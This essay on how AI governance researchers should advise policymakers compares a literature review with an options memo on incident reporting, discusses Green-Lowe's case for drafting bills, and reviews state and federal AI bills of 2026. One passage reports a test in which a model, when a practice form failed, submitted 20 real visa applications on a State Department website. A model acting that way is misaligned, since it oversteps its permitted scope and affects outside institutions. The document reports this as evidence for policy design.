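Suppose the chair of a US Senate committee is deciding whether a bill should require AI developers to report incidents to the federal government. The chair, the costs and the numbers of warnings are fictional, but the laws and publications are real. A literature review might begin like this:

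> There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has already happened, while broader definitions include events that could have caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition, describes seven dimensions of reporting systems, and examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

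This would be useful to a researcher, or to whoever drafts the bill's definitions. The chair, however, would learn nothing from it about how to decide. A memo might begin like this:

> The committee has to decide by Friday whether its bill should make AI developers report incidents to the federal government. We recommend requiring reports of serious incidents, but not yet of near misses. NIST, the federal standards agency, would need six new staff at a cost of $1.5 million a year, and we expect it would get about four useful warnings a year instead of one. We are fairly confident this is better than leaving the law alone. We are less sure about leaving out near misses, and would include them if we expected the total to rise above ten warnings a year.

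A useful warning here is a report that lets someone fix a danger before it causes serious harm. The rest of the memo has to justify these sentences, starting with the status quo.

Option A keeps existing duties, which in late 2026 come mostly from state laws. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported in September that no general federal rule required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

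New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). It gives companies 72 hours to report most incidents and 24 hours to report those involving imminent danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. New York uses California's definition of an incident. Much of that definition depends on death or injury, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm occurs.

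The federal position is also changing. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that include notifying the government. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has asked a defence official to design a process for doing so. An adviser who wrote that no reporting exists would therefore exaggerate the case for a new law.

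Advisers elsewhere would have to describe a different option A. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, lists 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting and 78 places where its researchers looked for such a provision and found none.

Option B requires developers to report serious incidents, meaning those that caused harm, to NIST. Option C adds near misses. The boundary between them needs care. In a test by Anthropic that Hoefer describes, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them. Under Option B, developers would not have to report this because it caused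 no harm, although it looks much like what the federal guidance calls a control incident.

With each post costing $250,000 a year, the options compare as follows:

| | A: existing duties | B: serious incidents | C: serious incidents and near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal posts | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Cost a year | $0 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Useful warnings a year | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Cost per extra warning | – | $0.5 million, compared with A | $3 million, compared with B |

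Suppose the chair would pay up to $1 million for an extra warning. B is well within that limit, but C exceeds it. The choice of comparison matters, as Baldwin would expect. Compared with A, C brings five extra warnings for $7.5 million, or $1.5 million each, so a chair willing to pay $2 million per warning would think it a good buy. But B would provide three of those warnings, and the other two cost $3 million each. Simon's point applies too, because the extra $6 million for C would pay for 24 people to do something else, such as testing models before release.

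The whole recommendation on near misses depends on the weakest number in the table, C's six warnings, which nobody can yet estimate with much confidence. If C produced 16, it would add 12 to B's four for the same $6 million, and the cost of each extra warning would fall from $3 million to $0.5 million. At the chair's limit of $1 million per extra warning, the advice changes once C produces more than ten.

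There are arguments for raising it and for lowering it. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. But he also explains that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. If companies respond by writing down less, a legal duty to report near misses could produce many reports but few warnings. C might need protections for candid reports to be worth 30 posts.

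The government could improve the estimate cheaply by counting how many reports turn out to be useful among those sent through its new guidance's existing voluntary channels for near misses. This count might understate what a legal duty would produce, since companies can keep their most embarrassing cases to themselves. State reports could also help. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It also treats the sorting of incident information as something California has yet to decide on. Many of C's extra staff would presumably do this sorting, so the figure of 30 posts is uncertain too.

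The memo should also state what the table leaves out. The table omits the cost to companies, which might have to report the same incident to several states and to Washington, though NIST could reduce this by accepting a copy of the state report. It also counts all warnings equally, when one that prevented a catastrophe would be worth more than all the others together. If near misses are better at revealing that kind of danger, the table understates the value of C. Finally, the committee can create the duty, but other legislators would have to agree to fund the posts.

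None of this weakens the case for B over A very much. Even if B produced three warnings instead of four, each extra warning would cost $0.75 million, still within the chair's limit. The adviser can therefore recommend B with some confidence and suggest that the committee reconsider near misses after a year of voluntary reports. If the chair agrees, the next request may well be for draft legislative language, which Shaikh says policymakers want from researchers.

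## How AI governance researchers apply the advice

Some advocates of AI regulation go further than Byman and ask researchers for finished bills. Jason Green-Lowe makes the fullest case for this in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. He argues that the field has plenty of policy ideas and far too few people showing them to politicians. His first post appealed for money to keep CAIP open, so he stood to gain if funders accepted his argument.

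### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe used websites and LinkedIn pages to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He made snap judgements about whom to include and didn't publish the list. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, which wouldn't affect his argument much.

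Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because policy research has no effect until someone uses it to persuade a politician, and the fewer people a field has, the fewer it can spare for research. He ranks work by how many steps it is from a law that changes what AI companies do. Lobbying is one step away, drafting a bill is two, and commenting on someone else's proposal is three. Papers that categorise risks or theorise about governance are at least four steps away, as a literature review presumably would be.

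Much of this depends on his claim, made almost in passing, that nearly any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on the status quo. If so, there is little point in comparing options carefully. But if some popular proposals would do harm, more advocates would also help those proposals pass.

### From an idea to a bill

Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers have proposed but nobody has worked out in enough detail to enact. In 2020, for example, the research institute GovAI suggested that AI companies promise in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. Its paper included a possible scale of contributions, like tax brackets, but no clause that a company could add to its charter. The list also includes an antitrust waiver for companies that meet to agree on safety standards, compulsory insurance for developers,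 and an international crisis hotline. CAIP itself had worked on the insurance idea but never settled how much cover to require.

He tells researchers to write the missing bill or clause, or at least a white paper that argues for one specific proposal. For example, he advises against just suggesting that the government could make owners of advanced AI chips register where the chips are. He would rather read that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every Nvidia H100 and A100 chip. An official could estimate the cost of the second version in an afternoon, and a critic could ask why it needs three agents rather than thirty.

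A specific proposal can still be wrong. A rule that names particular chips is easy to get round, and Green-Lowe himself says that banning exports of the A100 while allowing the similar A800 is ineffective. He also questions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that governments could ban lethal autonomous weapons weighing less than 400 grams. That figure seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls, so it may not separate drones built to kill people from weapons built to destroy tanks.

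Drafting model legislation, the text it wanted lawmakers to adopt, taught CAIP that NIST was the wrong agency to run its proposed new office. A literature review would have missed this. People kept asking which department would run the office, so CAIP talked to NIST employees and learned that the agency doesn't regulate and had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024. The adviser in the invented incident-reporting example, who gave the job to NIST, would also need to talk to its employees.

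Researchers can be this specific without writing legal text. Green-Lowe praises *An Early Warning System for AI*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, because it gives a budget and a staff estimate, says where the new office would sit, and explains step by step who would do what. A legislator who liked it could give it to Congress's drafting lawyers to turn into a bill.

Many researchers work for charities, which can do only a little lobbying under US tax law, and some are nervous about taking sides. Green-Lowe answers that the law lets nonpartisan research "advocate a particular position or viewpoint" if it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A charity might avoid endorsing a bill that Congress is debating, but it can still write that one kind of policy works better than another. The requirement to present the facts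 fully and fairly is in tension with the rest of his advice, because readers can hardly judge a proposal without knowing something about the alternatives.

He wants researchers to pick the best proposal and explain why it is best, rather than take policymakers through the pros and cons of those alternatives, because comparing options takes time that a politician could spend persuading colleagues to back a bill. This approach keeps the recommendation from an options memo and drops the rest. It may suit the people CAIP was lobbying, since Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. It works much less well for a committee choosing between rival bills, and even a hurried staffer may ask why the obvious alternative is worse. An adviser can make the comparison beforehand and have it ready if asked.

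### Four questions

To be reasonably concrete, a proposal for a new rule has to specify who must act, what they must do, who decides whether they have done it, and what happens if they haven't.

Suppose campaigners want hens kept out of cages. Aiming the rule at "the meat industry" will start an argument about small family farms, but aiming it at anyone who sells more than 100 eggs a year gives farmers a threshold to bargain over. Farmers who would drop their opposition if the threshold were 100,000 eggs have offered a compromise, while those who would reject any threshold are probably objecting to something else.

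The same questions apply to a rule that frontier AI developers must publish model cards, which describe a model and how its developer tested it. The rule could define a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, and it would have to define a model card. Deciding who has complied is harder. A school can turn away unvaccinated children, but AI Lab Watch, a project that collected data on developers' safety practices, gave no yes-or-no verdicts, and developers had no reason to expect any consequences from a bad result. Penalties may also mean little if they are rarely imposed, as with American drivers, who can in theory go to jail for speeding but almost never do.

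The four questions test whether a proposal is clear. A clear proposal can be a bad one, so researchers still have to weigh its costs and limits, as in Byman's steps.

One reader of the sequence, who said they were not a policy professional, had a similar worry about the orphaned policies. They thought the field should have far more ideas than drafted bills, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some that look promising would do harm. On a quick look through the list, only four of the eleven policies seemed clearly good to them. They thought compulsory insurance and easier visas for AI researchers could have either helped or done harm.

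Green-Lowe replied that he would accept five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but not five or ten times as much work on ideas as on drafting. He added that the field has no process for rigorously comparing its ideas and choosing a few to pursue. This concedes a lot, because someone has to compare the options before an advocate can know which one to promote.

### What became of CAIP

CAIP failed to raise enough money and closed in 2025. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three offices accepted changes it proposed to their draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office. Congress never passed CAIP's model legislation, which would have required licences for advanced AI and evaluations by independent auditors. A former employee who later reviewed the group's work concluded that nobody really knows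 how much difference it made.

The closure is weak evidence against the approach. The same employee blamed hasty hiring, disagreements over direction and funders who set too high a bar for advocacy, none of which bears on whether a bill is more useful than a paper. The timing of CAIP's cost estimate is more telling. *AI Policy Weekly #77* reports that the group finished estimating what its model legislation would cost government and industry in its last normal week of work, though an official comparing options would have wanted that figure at the start.

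In July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a think tank that does similar work, took up the argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, reusing the 3.6 ratio and admitting to a stake in the answer. The post argues that companies aren't applying well-known safety practices, so another clever proposal would add little. One reader doubted that those practices would be enough. CeSIA's head replied that measures such as incident reporting and outside testing would also show whether they were. The post still supports research on open questions, such as whether AI systems could be sentient.

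### Evidence without recommendations

Other researchers deliberately give policymakers only the evidence. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked for a regular scientific review of the most capable AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, and it does not recommend specific policies. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated people to the advisory panel. Those countries and organisations would be unlikely to agree on one set of rules, so the report's mandate alone is probably enough reason to leave out recommendations.

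Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition has moved somewhat closer to informing decisions, with scenarios and forecasts of how AI might develop and a long chapter on managing the risks. Some people doubt that such reviews are neutral in what they leave out. When an update to the first edition appeared in October 2025, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy complained that it didn't discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. The 2026 edition has a section on loss of control.

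Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel that released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may get it too late to act.

The methods for judging evidence about AI are also immature. Health researchers can grade studies with an established system, GRADE, but AI policy has no comparable standard. Experts disagree even about what would count as credible evidence that advanced models make it easier to build biological weapons. For the first edition of the international report, the writers judged for themselves how original, influential and open about its methods each source was. Whitty's advice to put synthesis first is therefore harder to follow in AI than in medicine.

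Waiting for better evidence can also serve people who want no rules, as when tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. Some AI policy researchers respond by recommending policies that would produce evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, collect reports of harm after release, and legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith. An adviser can recommend these measures without first knowing how large the risks are, though they still have drawbacks and need to be compared with other options.

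In California, a report that offered principles did lead to a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their final report, published in June 2025, they favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside evaluation of models, but took no position on particular legislation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, already had a narrower bill before the legislature and expanded it to reflect the report's principles. Newsom signed it that September.

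The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require independent audits. The experts' principles had an effect partly because a legislator was ready to turn them into legal text, and he and his colleagues still had to decide which ones to make mandatory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California returned to the question of outside scrutiny in November 2026, when it unveiled proposals for independent monitors at AI labs and for emergency shutdowns.

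### The bills of late 2026

Legal text is less scarce in Washington than it was. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. This fits Green-Lowe's argument for more advocates better than his argument for more drafting.

By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. CAIP's plan also included an office in the Commerce Department, but this similarity alone doesn't show that the sponsors used its draft.

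The proposals differ in ways that a summary ending there would miss. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An official who expects a dangerous model within a year would have to weigh that delay against the bill's stronger powers.

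The details also matter to groups that have already said what they want. In September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act would give states that freedom, but it would not create mandatory safety standards set by the government.

Specific text can also embarrass whoever wrote it. The AI company Anthropic has long presented itself as a supporter of tough regulation. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous release legally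 harder to stop than it already was.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim reports that AI safety advocates widely criticised the bill. Critics could not have objected to specific clauses if the company had published only a general statement in favour of regulation.

But they saw the clause only because somebody leaked it. A finished bill saves a busy office work because its drafters have already made dozens of choices, and an office with half an hour a year for AI may not notice them all. Researchers who write model legislation could reduce this problem by publishing it with a short note on the main choices they made and the alternatives they rejected.

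### When surveys are cheap

AI models can now write a passable survey of a subject in minutes, so an official doesn't need a scholar who brings only a literature review. Deciding what to look for is harder to delegate to a model. For example, for *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and reported that only one mentioned "takeover." A reader thought this was misleading and had Claude, an AI model, check every submission for concerns about loss of control or something similar. Claude found 108 such submissions, or 7%.

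CeSIA's head then used another version of Claude to review 64 submissions that seemed most relevant. Only about nine described the risk in terms of extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The author agreed that the first search had been too narrow and promised to add caveats. The models made it easy to read all the submissions, but the count went from one to 108 to nine because people had asked different questions.

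Some evidence shows what models do badly, though it is already becoming outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems did well on some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones. The systems also had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. A survey that starts from a mistake about which studies matter could read well and still mislead an official.

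An evidence synthesis is more useful than a survey largely because it picks out the key findings, and an adviser needs the same skill to recommend anything. For now, judgement does seem to be the scarcer contribution, but models have improved quickly since February, so this may not last. Drafting is also getting easier, and Green-Lowe was already telling researchers in 2025 to have language models review their bills. Even if a model can write ten plausible bills in an afternoon, someone still has to ask the agency named in them whether it wants the job.
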